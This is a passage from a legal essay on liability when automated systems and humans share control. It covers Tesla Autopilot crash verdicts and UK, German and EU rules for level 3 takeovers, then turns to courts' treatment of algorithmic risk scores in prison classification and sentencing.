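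One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI removed, the victim's share rose to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, while the company's fell to 30. In 73 per cent of the cases where people had blamed the AI, they gave some of its share to the victim or the user. Much of that shift was everyone's share growing in proportion, but in 27 per cent of cases the victim or the user received more than proportional growth would explain.

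The cases did not involve cars, and the participants did not hear evidence or deliberate with eleven other people. But a verdict form in a car crash case also has no line for the software. A juror who blames the car has to assign that blame to the manufacturer as a percentage, and some jurors may assign part of it to the driver instead.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The first big American court test went better for the driver than Avery's scores would predict. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) that the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

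McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which took the car above his set speed and stopped the cruise control from braking, while Autopilot kept steering. Tesla argued that he had therefore overridden the system and was solely to blame. McGee accepted that he had been careless, but testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way.

The parties also disputed what the car had detected. Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have this data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from a chip in the car, and that Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Tesla's lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy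 and denied any intent to hide evidence. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead and should have warned McGee or braked.

By the braking formula, a driver at 62 mph who responds in 2.5 seconds needs about 4.5 seconds of warning, or 125 metres, to stop on a dry road. Cameras might not show a parked car clearly from that far away at night, but the end of a road is on the map, so a car can warn of it much earlier, or the manufacturer can prevent the system from running on that road at all.

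In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defectively designed. Mondaq's *Who's Liable When AI Takes the Wheel?* treats the ruling as a possible shift in courts' willingness to hold manufacturers liable. In August the jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and 67 per cent on McGee. Jurors faulted the company for doing too little to stop drivers from misusing Autopilot, according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025). The article describes the verdict as the first in which a jury found that a driver's negligence was not the only cause of such a fatal crash.

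### How the $243 million adds up

The jury set compensation for the death and the injuries at about $129 million. Florida generally uses several liability, under which each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Tesla's share was a third, or about $43 million. Tesla does not have to cover the other $86 million or so if McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, can't pay it. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, against Tesla alone. These came to $200 million, more than four fifths of Tesla's total.

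Many places instead use joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full compensation from any one defendant at fault. The table shows different rules applied to the same jury findings.

| Rule | What Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| Several liability, no punitive damages | $43 million |
| Joint and several liability, no punitive damages | $129 million |
| Several liability, punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's own share | About $170 million |
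| The verdict | $243 million |

Under several liability, every ten percentage points of fault that jurors shift from the manufacturer to the driver saves the manufacturer about $13 million. The victims may lose the same amount, because few drivers have that much money or insurance. A bias against drivers therefore harms injured pedestrians too. Joint and several liability protects victims from this harm, but a manufacturer with 1 per cent of the fault could have to pay all the damages. Some American states compromise by applying the joint rule only to a defendant with most of the fault. With a 51 per cent threshold, that rule would not have applied to Tesla here.

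Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. In the experiment, a live calculator showed participants the payments that would follow from the percentages they assigned as jurors. They rarely moved a share across a legal threshold, and the few who did gave reasons other than the payments.

### The appeal and the settlements

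In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the company. According to 凤凰网, they want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they say Florida law requires. That limit would reduce the punitive damages only if the court triples Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, because tripling the full $129 million gives $387 million, far more than the jury awarded.

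Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the court that the verdict could stifle the development of new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). Angulo and Benavides's estate replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

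One verdict is a poor guide to what other juries will do. Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot in 2023, and Stewart and Gallegos (2025) describe verdicts as split between Tesla and the people injured. But the Benavides verdict appears to have made Tesla more willing to pay to avoid a trial. Reuters reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle that case for $60 million. In September 2025, weeks after losing it, the company settled two California lawsuits over fatal crashes in 2019, one of which killed 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the verdict raised the settlement amounts. Settlements also keep evidence about a car's design out of open court, where regulators and later victims could have used it.

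### The Texas crash of 2026

In July 2026, the NTSB reported that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash in Katy, Texas, had overridden the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026). The Model 3 had left a residential street at more than 70 mph in June, broken through the brick wall of a house and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. The crash at first looked like a stronger case against Tesla because the driver, Michael Butler, told police that the system had been on.

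According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, Butler said he had switched the system on while changing the music and had then passed out. Authorities found no drugs or alcohol that would explain his loss of consciousness. Nobody touched the brake in the final minutes. Avila's family has sued Butler and Tesla for negligence, and prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter.

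Drivers were pressing the accelerator in both the Texas and the Florida crash, so that fact alone can't decide who is liable. In Florida, Autopilot was still steering towards the end of a road, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should never have let it run there. In Texas, the driver shut the driving system off by pressing the pedal, so there was no handover by the car that could have come at the wrong time. On the evidence so far, a claim that the software drove into the house would fail.

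The NTSB's findings are preliminary and do not explain why Butler pressed the pedal. If he was unconscious, he may be less to blame than the pedal data suggests. The family could also argue that a car with cameras should not accelerate to 70 mph towards a house, even if the driver is pressing the pedal. That would be a claim about a missing safeguard, which any modern car might lack, and they would have to show that a reasonable design could have overridden the pedal without endangering drivers who need to accelerate.

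The early reports show how much liability depends on recorded data. Local authorities initially said that the assistance system had been engaged at impact. The data helped the manufacturer in Texas and the victims in Florida, which is a good reason to require carmakers to keep it and hand it over in every case.

### Who is liable in each second

American courts mostly decide liability case by case after a crash. Other legal systems assign some of it in advance, according to who was supposed to be driving. The table compares these approaches when someone is using a level 3 car as intended, and the car issues a takeover request and then hits somebody.

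| Rule | Before the takeover request | After the request, while the car still drives | After the driver takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver always responsible | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| UK, prosecution for bad driving | The user is immune | The user is immune until the time allowed for takeover runs out | Driver |
| UK, compensation | Insurer, which can reclaim the money from the manufacturer | Insurer | Insurer, if the driver was at fault |
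| Germany, compensation | The car's keeper, and the driver if at fault | The same, and a driver who delays without excuse is at fault | The keeper, and the driver if at fault |
| EU product liability | Manufacturer, if a defect caused the harm | Manufacturer, on the same condition | Manufacturer, on the same condition, even if the driver also made a mistake |

Holding the driver responsible throughout is simple, and it is roughly what the New Jersey judge did in Milton Packin's cruise control case in 1969. It still makes some sense at level 2, where the driver is meant to be watching. At level 3 it is unfair, because the manufacturer has told the driver that he may look away. Some American states have moved in the other direction. According to Mondaq, Tennessee treats the automated driving system as the legal driver when deciding whether a vehicle's owner is liable.

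Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in such a car the user-in-charge. While an approved system is driving, prosecutors can't charge that person with offences that arise from how the car drives, such as dangerous driving or speeding. The immunity continues after the car asks the person to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand, and ends when the time allowed for responding runs out. The user remains responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. The government has been planning to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

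Losing immunity does not make a user guilty, because prosecutors still have to prove an offence. But immunity ends as soon as the period for responding does. If that period is ten seconds, a user who has not responded after eleven is no longer immune, although some of the drivers in the British simulators took that long without any sign of recklessness.

The immunity also gives a nervous user a reason to wait. Someone who grabs the wheel after three seconds becomes the driver of a car that may already be heading for a crash, while someone who does nothing stays immune. Ju and Kim raise this worry about level 3 cars in general in *Willingness to take responsibility* (2024). They asked people whether they would take over if the car was about to sacrifice either its driver or a group of pedestrians. About 88 per cent would take over to save themselves, but only 59 per cent would do so to save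 the pedestrians. These answers don't establish that liability explains the difference. Awad and colleagues (2018) likewise speculate that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's mistakes so that the machine gets the blame.

The obvious remedy is to judge a driver who takes over by what a competent person could have done in the same position with the same time left. Ordinary negligence law already allows this.

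Germany sets no fixed deadline for taking back control. Since 2017, its Road Traffic Act has let drivers turn away from the traffic while a level 3 system is on, as long as they stay alert enough to take over "without undue delay" when the system alerts them, or when it should be obvious to them that it can no longer handle the situation. A court can therefore consider whether a particular driver's delay of four or eleven seconds was excusable. This is fairer to slow but careful drivers than a fixed deadline, but drivers cannot know in advance exactly how long they have.

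In Germany, a crash victim can claim compensation without first establishing who was at fault, because the keeper of a car, usually its owner, is liable for the harm it does even without fault, and compulsory insurance pays. The driver is also liable unless he can show that he was not at fault. Parliament doubled the limits on the keeper's strict liability for automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident. It also required automated cars to record when control passes between the driver and the system and when the system prompts the driver to take over, so that insurers can reconstruct the sequence of events.

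### Paying the victim first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 goes further on compensation by requiring the insurer to pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, even if the injured person was in the driver's seat. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It may refuse to pay an owner who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they knew was safety-critical.

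Having the insurer pay first and then recover the money from the manufacturer suits late handovers well, because the injured pedestrian does not need to prove in which second the mistake happened. An insurer with engineers and thousands of similar claims is also better placed than a victim's family to sue a carmaker. But if a lawsuit would cost more than the claim is worth, the insurer may spread the loss over everybody's premiums instead, leaving drivers to pay for a design fault. Regulators could watch for this by checking how often insurers recover money from manufacturers.

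The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives victims a more direct claim against the manufacturer. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, while older cars stay under the 1985 rules. Liability is strict, so victims need not prove carelessness. The directive expressly counts software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects from its own later updates. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no American state, by contrast, has enacted strict liability specifically for AI products.

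Three of its rules matter especially for handovers. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. That would have given Tesla a strong reason to find the Florida data. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. If a level 3 car hits a stopped lorry four seconds after asking for a takeover, the victim can point out that Regulation 157 requires the car to keep avoiding obstacles during those seconds.

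The remaining rule, on shared fault, is that a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because somebody else, such as the driver, contributed to the harm. If a European court made the same findings as the Florida jury, the pedestrian's family could claim all of the compensation from the manufacturer, which would then have to pursue the driver for his share. European courts would probably award a much smaller sum, and the directive provides no punitive damages. A court may, however, reduce the driver's own claim if his carelessness contributed to his injuries.

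The directive helps claimants less than it appears to when a system works exactly as its maker described. If a level 2 car warns its driver two seconds before a barrier, and the manufacturer stated in the manual that the driver must always watch the road, the manufacturer will argue that nothing was defective. The court has to decide what safety people are entitled to expect, given how drivers can reasonably be expected to behave. Research on attention is therefore evidence about whether the car was defective, since a manufacturer that knows drivers stop watching the road can hardly design the car on the assumption that they won't.

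### Making both sides answer

Wagner objects that most regulation follows "binary liability", governing either the human or the machine, when many systems depend on both. Rules on automated decisions stop applying once a person gives formal approval, and rules about people assume that they are in control, so neither set fits quasi-automation. The argument against holding only the driver or only the manufacturer liable is that they share control of the car in the last ten seconds before a crash, since the manufacturer decided when the warning would sound and the driver decided whether to look at a phone.

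The Florida verdict split liability 67 to 33 between the driver and the manufacturer. In Tempe, only the Uber operator was prosecuted, because the county attorney saw no basis for charging the company. Criminal law is less suited to shared liability, because a prison sentence can't be divided according to each party's share of the fault. In Britain, a user may be immune from prosecution while an insurer pays compensation and a manufacturer eventually reimburses the insurer. This arrangement shows that a legal system can handle punishment, compensation and prevention separately.

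In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), the law professor Charlotte Tschider argues that liability should shift from the human in the loop, such as a driver, to the people who make choices at every stage of building an AI system, from selecting the data to testing the result. She finds that existing law makes this hard. Contracts limit what companies owe, the source of a fault is difficult to trace, and injured people often recover nothing.

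A simple example with invented figures supports part of her case. Suppose a better driver-monitoring system would cost a manufacturer $100 million and prevent crashes that would cause $300 million of harm. Society gains $200 million if the manufacturer installs it. If courts hold drivers liable for all the harm, the manufacturer saves nothing in damages by installing the system. If the manufacturer is liable for a third, it saves $100 million, which only covers the system's cost. It has a clear financial reason to install the system only if its share is larger, unless buyers will pay extra for it or a regulator requires it. Individual drivers can't make this improvement themselves, however much they have to pay after a crash.

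Shifting all liability to designers would weaken one reason for drivers to be careful, although drivers would still risk death, prosecution and the loss of their licences. It would also raise the price of cars for people who use the systems properly. Avery adds that strict liability for manufacturers is harder to justify when a driver still has a role, because some drivers are negligent and others are not. Adding safeguards does not always help either, because drivers have little reason to use automation that constantly requires their attention.

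Two groups whose clients have money at stake disagree about the effect of the Florida verdict. A manufacturers' trade association told the appeals court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages companies to make better and safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

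The manufacturers are right that they should not have to pay for every crash a bad driver causes. A company that sells an ordinary car owes nothing when its owner drives drunk, and if Butler floored the accelerator deliberately, Tesla should probably owe nothing for that either. But the jury in the Florida case already applied this principle to the compensation by holding McGee responsible for two thirds of it. Tesla can more reasonably dispute the $200 million in punitive damages, which depends on how badly the company behaved, not on McGee's share.

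Their argument is weaker when the product predictably encourages the carelessness. Avery points to a standard American statement of product law under which a warning is not enough if a reasonable design could remove the danger. A driver who reaches for his phone because the car has steered itself well for months is careless, but any manufacturer could have expected him to do so. The manufacturer should pay a share if a practical change to the car, such as keeping the system off unsuitable roads or braking sooner, would have prevented the harm despite that carelessness. If the driver would have crashed anyway in a car with no automation, he should generally bear the cost alone.

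## Assigning liability for a wrong decision about a prisoner

A pedestrian hit by a car can usually claim from an insurer, whether a person or an automated system was driving. No similar insurance covers decisions about a prisoner's security category or release date, so anyone harmed by a wrong decision has to identify a defendant, show which duty that defendant broke, and overcome any immunity that protects public officials.

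A prisoner may bring a claim if staff restrict him too much or hold him past his release date. A cellmate, an officer or a stranger in the street may also bring one if attacked by a prisoner whom staff wrongly placed or released.

### Attacks on other prisoners

In 1989 US federal officials moved Dee Farmer, a transgender woman serving a sentence for credit card fraud, to a men's penitentiary in Indiana. She alleged that another prisoner beat and raped her in her cell within two weeks. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court used her case to set the test for claims that officials failed to protect a prisoner. An official violates the ban on cruel and unusual punishment only through "deliberate indifference", which means knowing of a substantial risk of serious harm and failing to respond reasonably. Unlike in negligence, it is not enough that the official should have known of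 the risk. The Court reasoned that failing to notice a danger, even carelessly, does not amount to inflicting punishment.

A jury may infer that an official knew of a risk because it was obvious. The official can respond that he didn't notice the risk, or that he honestly but wrongly thought it was small, but he can't escape liability by refusing to check something he strongly suspected.

The European Court of Human Rights applies a stricter standard to the state. In November 1994, staff at Chelmsford prison in England put Richard Linford in a cell with Christopher Edwards, and Linford killed him. Linford had a history of violence, including an attack on an earlier cellmate, and doctors had been considering compulsory treatment. The police didn't fill in the form for exceptional risks because the officer didn't know it existed. The health worker who screened Linford at the prison knew only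 that he had been "difficult" at the police station.

In *Edwards v. United Kingdom* (2002), the court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable measures. It counted what the police, doctors and courts knew as well as the prison. The health worker's ignorance was therefore part of the breach, whereas under the American test it would have been his defence. About fifteen years after the killing, the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/ResDH(2009)145* (2009) closed the case following a review of Britain's response.

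Neither court was dealing with a risk score. The table applies their tests to one.

| What happened to the score | US claim against the officer | European claim against the state |
|---|---|---|
| Staff saw a high score and took reasonable precautions | Fails, even if the attack still happened | Probably fails |
| Staff saw a high score and did nothing | The score is evidence that the officer knew, though he may say he thought the risk small | Strong evidence that the state knew |
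| Staff could have opened it but ignored it | Fails, unless the officer strongly suspected the danger and avoided looking | Evidence that the state ought to have known |
| Another agency had it and never sent it | Fails | May succeed, as in *Edwards* |
| The score was wrongly low | Fails if the officer believed it | Depends on what else the authorities knew |

Even a high score is limited evidence of the immediate risk that the European test requires, because most scores cover a year or more. If the English violence estimator predicted that a man would be involved in two incidents a year, and they happened at random, the chance of one in any particular week would be about 4 per cent. Many incidents are also minor. A victim's family would need something more specific, such as a threat or a recent attack, and could then use the score to show that staff had reason to take it seriously.

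The American test also gives officers a reason not to look at a prisoner's score. An officer who reads a high score and leaves the prisoner where he is creates evidence against himself, while a colleague who never opens the file is safer from liability. The Court doubted that officials would choose to stay ignorant to protect themselves. Its rule about strong suspicions should deter some of them from doing so, but an officer who approves forms in a hurry may have no suspicions.

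A prisoner in danger can ask for an injunction without waiting to be attacked, but getting one may have become harder in part of the United States. Law360's *Judge Denies Relief In Challenge To La. Forced Prison Labor* (2026) describes a ruling on farm work in extreme heat at Louisiana's Angola prison. Judge Brian Jackson found that officials knew of the danger, but he refused a permanent injunction because a March 2026 appeals ruling appeared to mean that they could not be found deliberately indifferent if they had partly addressed it. On that reasoning, a prison sued over a dangerous scoring system could add a human review step and argue that it was no longer indifferent, before anyone knew whether the reviewers caught errors.

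### Attacks on the public

*Farmer* protects only people in custody. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), the US Supreme Court rejected a federal civil rights claim by the family of a 15-year-old girl murdered by a parolee five months after his release. The Court considered the death too remote from the parole decision and upheld a California statute that gave officials immunity for such decisions. American victims of released prisoners therefore depend mainly on state law. Washington State has accepted liability for negligence on much the same terms as a private defendant, which helped families obtain settlements after its early releases.

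The European Court of Human Rights has recognised a duty to protect the public from prisoners on release, and two Italian cases show when a state breaches it. In *Mastromatteo* (2002), prisoners on leave or day release had taken part in a murder. The court found no breach, because judges had released them based on favourable reports and had no particular reason to expect violence. In *Maiorano* (2009), judges had ignored warning signs in the record of Angelo Izzo, who was serving a life sentence for murder, and granted him day release. Officials then failed to report that he was breaking his conditions, and he killed two women. The court held Italy responsible.

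A low risk score would help officials, as the favourable reports did in *Mastromatteo*. But it would be a poor excuse if they had ignored reports of recent misconduct, especially if the software did not take such reports into account.

### Prisoners held too strictly or too long

English law treats these two wrongs very differently. Michelle Evans spent 59 days too long in Brockhill prison because the governor had calculated her release date by a method that the courts had approved and later rejected. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in 2000 that he was still liable for false imprisonment, and she received £5,000. By the same reasoning, a governor who held a prisoner too long because of faulty software would also be liable.

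In *Hague* (1991), the House of Lords held that someone lawfully in prison can't sue the governor for false imprisonment over conditions that are stricter than they should be. A prisoner wrongly placed in too high a security category therefore can't sue on that ground. He may have another claim if staff negligently injure him or violate his human rights. Otherwise, the most he can usually get is a fresh decision, however many months he has spent in the wrong category.

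In the United States, a prisoner has a constitutional right to a fair procedure over his placement only if the placement imposes an "atypical and significant hardship" compared with ordinary prison life. Most moves between security levels don't qualify. In February 2026 Judge Timothy Kelly found that a transfer to ADX Florence, the federal prison in Colorado where men spend most of their time isolated, probably does. He temporarily blocked the transfer of 20 men whose death sentences President Biden had commuted, because there was evidence that senior officials had decided the outcome before the men's hearings (Davis Vanguard, *Federal Judge Halts Transfer of Commuted Prisoners to ADX Florence*, 2026).

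The case involved no algorithm, but its reasoning applies well to an official who approves whatever a computer suggests. A hearing is useless to a prisoner if the official conducting it will approve the transfer whatever the prisoner says. Automatic approval would be harder to prove when the suggestion comes from software. The 20 men had evidence of instructions from above, while a prisoner whose officer always accepts the computer's suggestion may have only statistics showing few overrides, and officers would also rarely need to override an accurate tool.

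### Ewert and the duty to check the tool

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, objected to five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to estimate his risk. The Métis are one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and the developers had tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. His scores had influenced decisions about his security level, parole and escorted leave. His expert witness thought the tools were probably biased to some extent, but could not tell whether the bias was trivial or serious because nobody had done the research.

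In *Ewert v. Canada*, the courts had to decide who should lose when nobody knew whether the prison service's risk assessment tools worked. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert, a prisoner, because he hadn't shown that the tools were likely to give false results. In 2018, a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the prison service. By statute, the service must take all reasonable steps to keep the information it uses about offenders accurate, and the majority held that this duty covers risk scores. The service had known about concerns about the tools since 2000 but had done no research into them. Two judges dissented, arguing that the service only had to record the scores correctly.

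The majority's approach is better for late human control. Neither the prisoner nor the officer who reads the score can run a validation study, because only the institution has the data, money and time to do so.

However, Ewert won little for himself. His constitutional claims failed because the lack of research meant he couldn't prove that the tools overstated his risk. His case began as a claim for damages, according to the Federal Court's *Ewert v. Canada* (2015), and ended with a declaration that the service had broken the law. The litigation lasted eighteen years, according to Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*. In a separate case, judges refused to certify a class action by Indigenous women who say the service overstated their risk, but allowed the lead plaintiff to rewrite her claim, according to Schofield's *Federal Court of Appeal decision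 keeps class action alive* (2025).

### Loomis and the judge's own reasons

Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial risk program. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the weighting of the factors secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016, in an opinion republished by California Courts (2024). It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his criminal history in the report and argue that the score was wrong. Checking the answers helps a defendant whose record contains an arrest that never happened, but not one whose score gives too much weight to correct answers.

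The court did limit how judges may use such scores. A score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in judging whether he can safely live in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any report that includes the score must warn that it describes groups, not individuals. The court also cited guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department that staff should expect to disagree with a score in about 10 per cent of cases.

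These limits are easy to satisfy on paper. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that the other factors were sufficient. Almost any decision-maker could make the same claim, and it would be hard to disprove. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges to set out on the record a meaningful process of reasoning about the score. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

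Prisoners may not get even this much protection. The court noted that the due process rules for sentencing may not apply to many routine correctional decisions, although COMPAS was originally designed for corrections staff. A prison officer could therefore see the same score without the five written warnings that a judge receives.

### Judicial review in England

An English prisoner normally has three months to ask the High Court to quash his security category. Officials who have discretion must use it, so a practice of accepting every computer suggestion would be unlawful even if most were right. A judge may also quash a decision that rests on an important factual mistake or unfair procedure. But judges give prisons more latitude than they give the Parole Board. In *Hassett and Price* (2017), the Court of Appeal treated category A reviews as internal management decisions, which need oral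 hearings less often.

The closest English equivalent of *Ewert* is *Bridges* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the police. Prisons have the same equality duty, so a prison service that buys a secret scoring system can't rely on the supplier's assurance that the system is fair.

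### When a person's approval is not a decision

Data protection law offers another way to challenge a decision, because some of its rules apply only if no person really decided. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and laws with suitable safeguards.

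Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that companies can avoid Article 22 just by setting up a review department, whose staff then carry responsibility without power. This overstates the loophole, because European regulators advised in 2018 that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. His argument is more convincing as a description of practice, since outsiders rarely see how a reviewer works.

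The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the result, SCHUFA because it hadn't decided anything and the lender because it didn't know how the score worked.

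The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers the classification and release of prisoners, because the GDPR excludes work by public authorities on criminal penalties. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person, unless the law authorises such decisions and provides at least a right to human intervention. The *SCHUFA* judgment interprets the GDPR, but the directive's wording is similar enough that a court could adopt the same reasoning. The argument for doing so would be strongest where an outside supplier calculates the score and prison staff almost always follow it.

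A case in Louisiana illustrates what such a rule is meant to prevent. bzh.life's *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені*, a Ukrainian news report drawing on a ProPublica investigation, describes Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair. A program called TIGER rated his risk of reoffending as moderate, so he could not apply for parole despite a clean disciplinary record. An EU country could pass a law allowing such an automated decision, but it would have to let Alexander ask for a person to review his case.

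Britain rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The definition also covers law enforcement data, so it applies to prisons. If a decision is solely automated, the prisoner generally has the right to be told about it, respond, have a person intervene and contest the result. The prison can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as public security, but a person must then genuinely reconsider the decision.

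This is a better test than asking whether an officer clicked a button, but a prisoner who proves that no human really decided his category mostly gains the right to have a human decide it. That person may choose the same category. The prisoner could also claim compensation for distress under British data protection law. The rules are likely to matter more to the prison service, which would have to show what its officers do with thousands of suggestions a month.

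Only one of these texts was written specifically for prisons, a non-binding recommendation on AI in prisons and probation that the Council of Europe, whose 46 members include the United Kingdom, adopted in October 2024. It calls for proportionate use, clear liability, explanations that people can follow, and a right to human review, and it also addresses the companies that design the systems. A prisoner can't sue for breach of it, but his lawyers can cite it as evidence of good practice. The Prison Reform Trust wants England to go further and create an independent arbiter who could order a prison to delete false data and then review the decision in full. That would help prisoners whose false records remain on file after a successful complaint.

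### Finding someone to sue

The officer's name is on the form, so he is the easiest person to identify. In the United States, he is also often the only person a prisoner can sue for damages in federal court, because the Constitution generally protects states from such claims. But qualified immunity shields him unless he violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established, and few earlier cases involve new software. Federal officers have gained more protection since *Farmer*, so a prisoner in Farmer's position today might have no claim for damages.

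Cities and counties have less protection because they can be liable for their policies and for failing to train staff when the need is obvious. In *Farmer*, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted this objective standard with the subjective one for individual officials, and said a government body's state of mind would be hard to determine. A county jail that gives officers two minutes per case could therefore be easier to sue than a state prison that does the same.

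The federal government accepts some claims for negligence but not those that arise from officials' use of discretion. In *Cohen v. United States* (1998), a prisoner sued after he was attacked by a man who, he argued, should not have been in a minimum-security prison. An appeals court dismissed the claim because classifying prisoners involves discretion. A government can therefore present an officer's freedom to disagree with the computer as a safeguard, and also use that freedom to avoid paying damages when the officer makes a wrong decision.

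Suppliers are also hard to hold liable. In 2017, a New Jersey court released a man before trial, and days later he killed Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that had developed the risk score the court used, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the score was not a product under the state's product liability law. The European Union's new product liability directive does treat software as a product, but it covers deaths, injuries and damage to property or data. It would therefore cover a year of unnecessary restriction only if the restriction caused a medically recognised psychological injury.

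Michigan may soon test these limits. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state planned to start a trial of a new classification system in some men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The nonprofit Recidiviz helped to develop the system. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30 per cent more accurately, but have not explained how they calculated that figure. According to bzh.life, it is unclear whether the software will make decisions by itself or only advise staff.

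Suppose the system ranks a violent man too low and he attacks his cellmate. The state is immune from damages in federal court, the officer who trusted the ranking did not know of the risk, and Recidiviz could argue that its software is not a product. If the system ranks a peaceful man too high, he would first have to show that his conditions were far harsher than ordinary prison life. The cellmate or the peaceful man might get an injunction or a remedy under state law, but each could lose without any court deciding whether the software worked.

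In England and Canada, prisoners can sue the government itself more easily, but a wrong security level, unlike a late release, rarely entitles them to damages.

### The charge of agency laundering

Institutions may like this arrangement because it lets them hide their own responsibility for a decision by passing it through something else. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) calls this "agency laundering", by analogy with a criminal passing money through a legitimate business. In the paper's example, a head of department wants to abolish a subject, so he appoints a committee that he knows will do it. When colleagues complain, he tells them to ask the committee.

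Applied to a prison service, their definition has five parts:

1. The service is responsible for classifying prisoners.
2. It gives some other process or person a part in causing the result.
3. It presents that part as neutral, reliable or otherwise reassuring.
4. This hides how much the service itself shaped the result.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for what happens.

When the other process is software, officials blame the computer. But Rubel and colleagues point out that a human in the loop can serve the same purpose. A service can choose the software, the workload and the deadline, and then say that an officer made the decision. Laundering requires more than Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person may absorb the blame without anyone having planned it. The institution must also fail to answer for its own choices.

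The defence is that officers have real discretion and use it. Staff in the first English trial rejected about 7 per cent of the suggested categories, and child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania were more likely to override a score when it was wrong. Delegation is also normal, since no prison service could function if its director classified every prisoner. Rubel and colleagues accept this, and say that a head of department who sincerely lets a committee decide, and answers for having set it up, is not laundering responsibility. They also find no laundering by the courts in *Loomis*, because the sentencing judge gave his own reasons, although they admit he might have made them up afterwards.

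The fifth condition is therefore the one to examine. To its credit, HMPPS has published its policy, some of its code and a description of its violence estimator. But without current figures on overrides and missed errors, its assurance that a human is always involved does not explain how the result came about.

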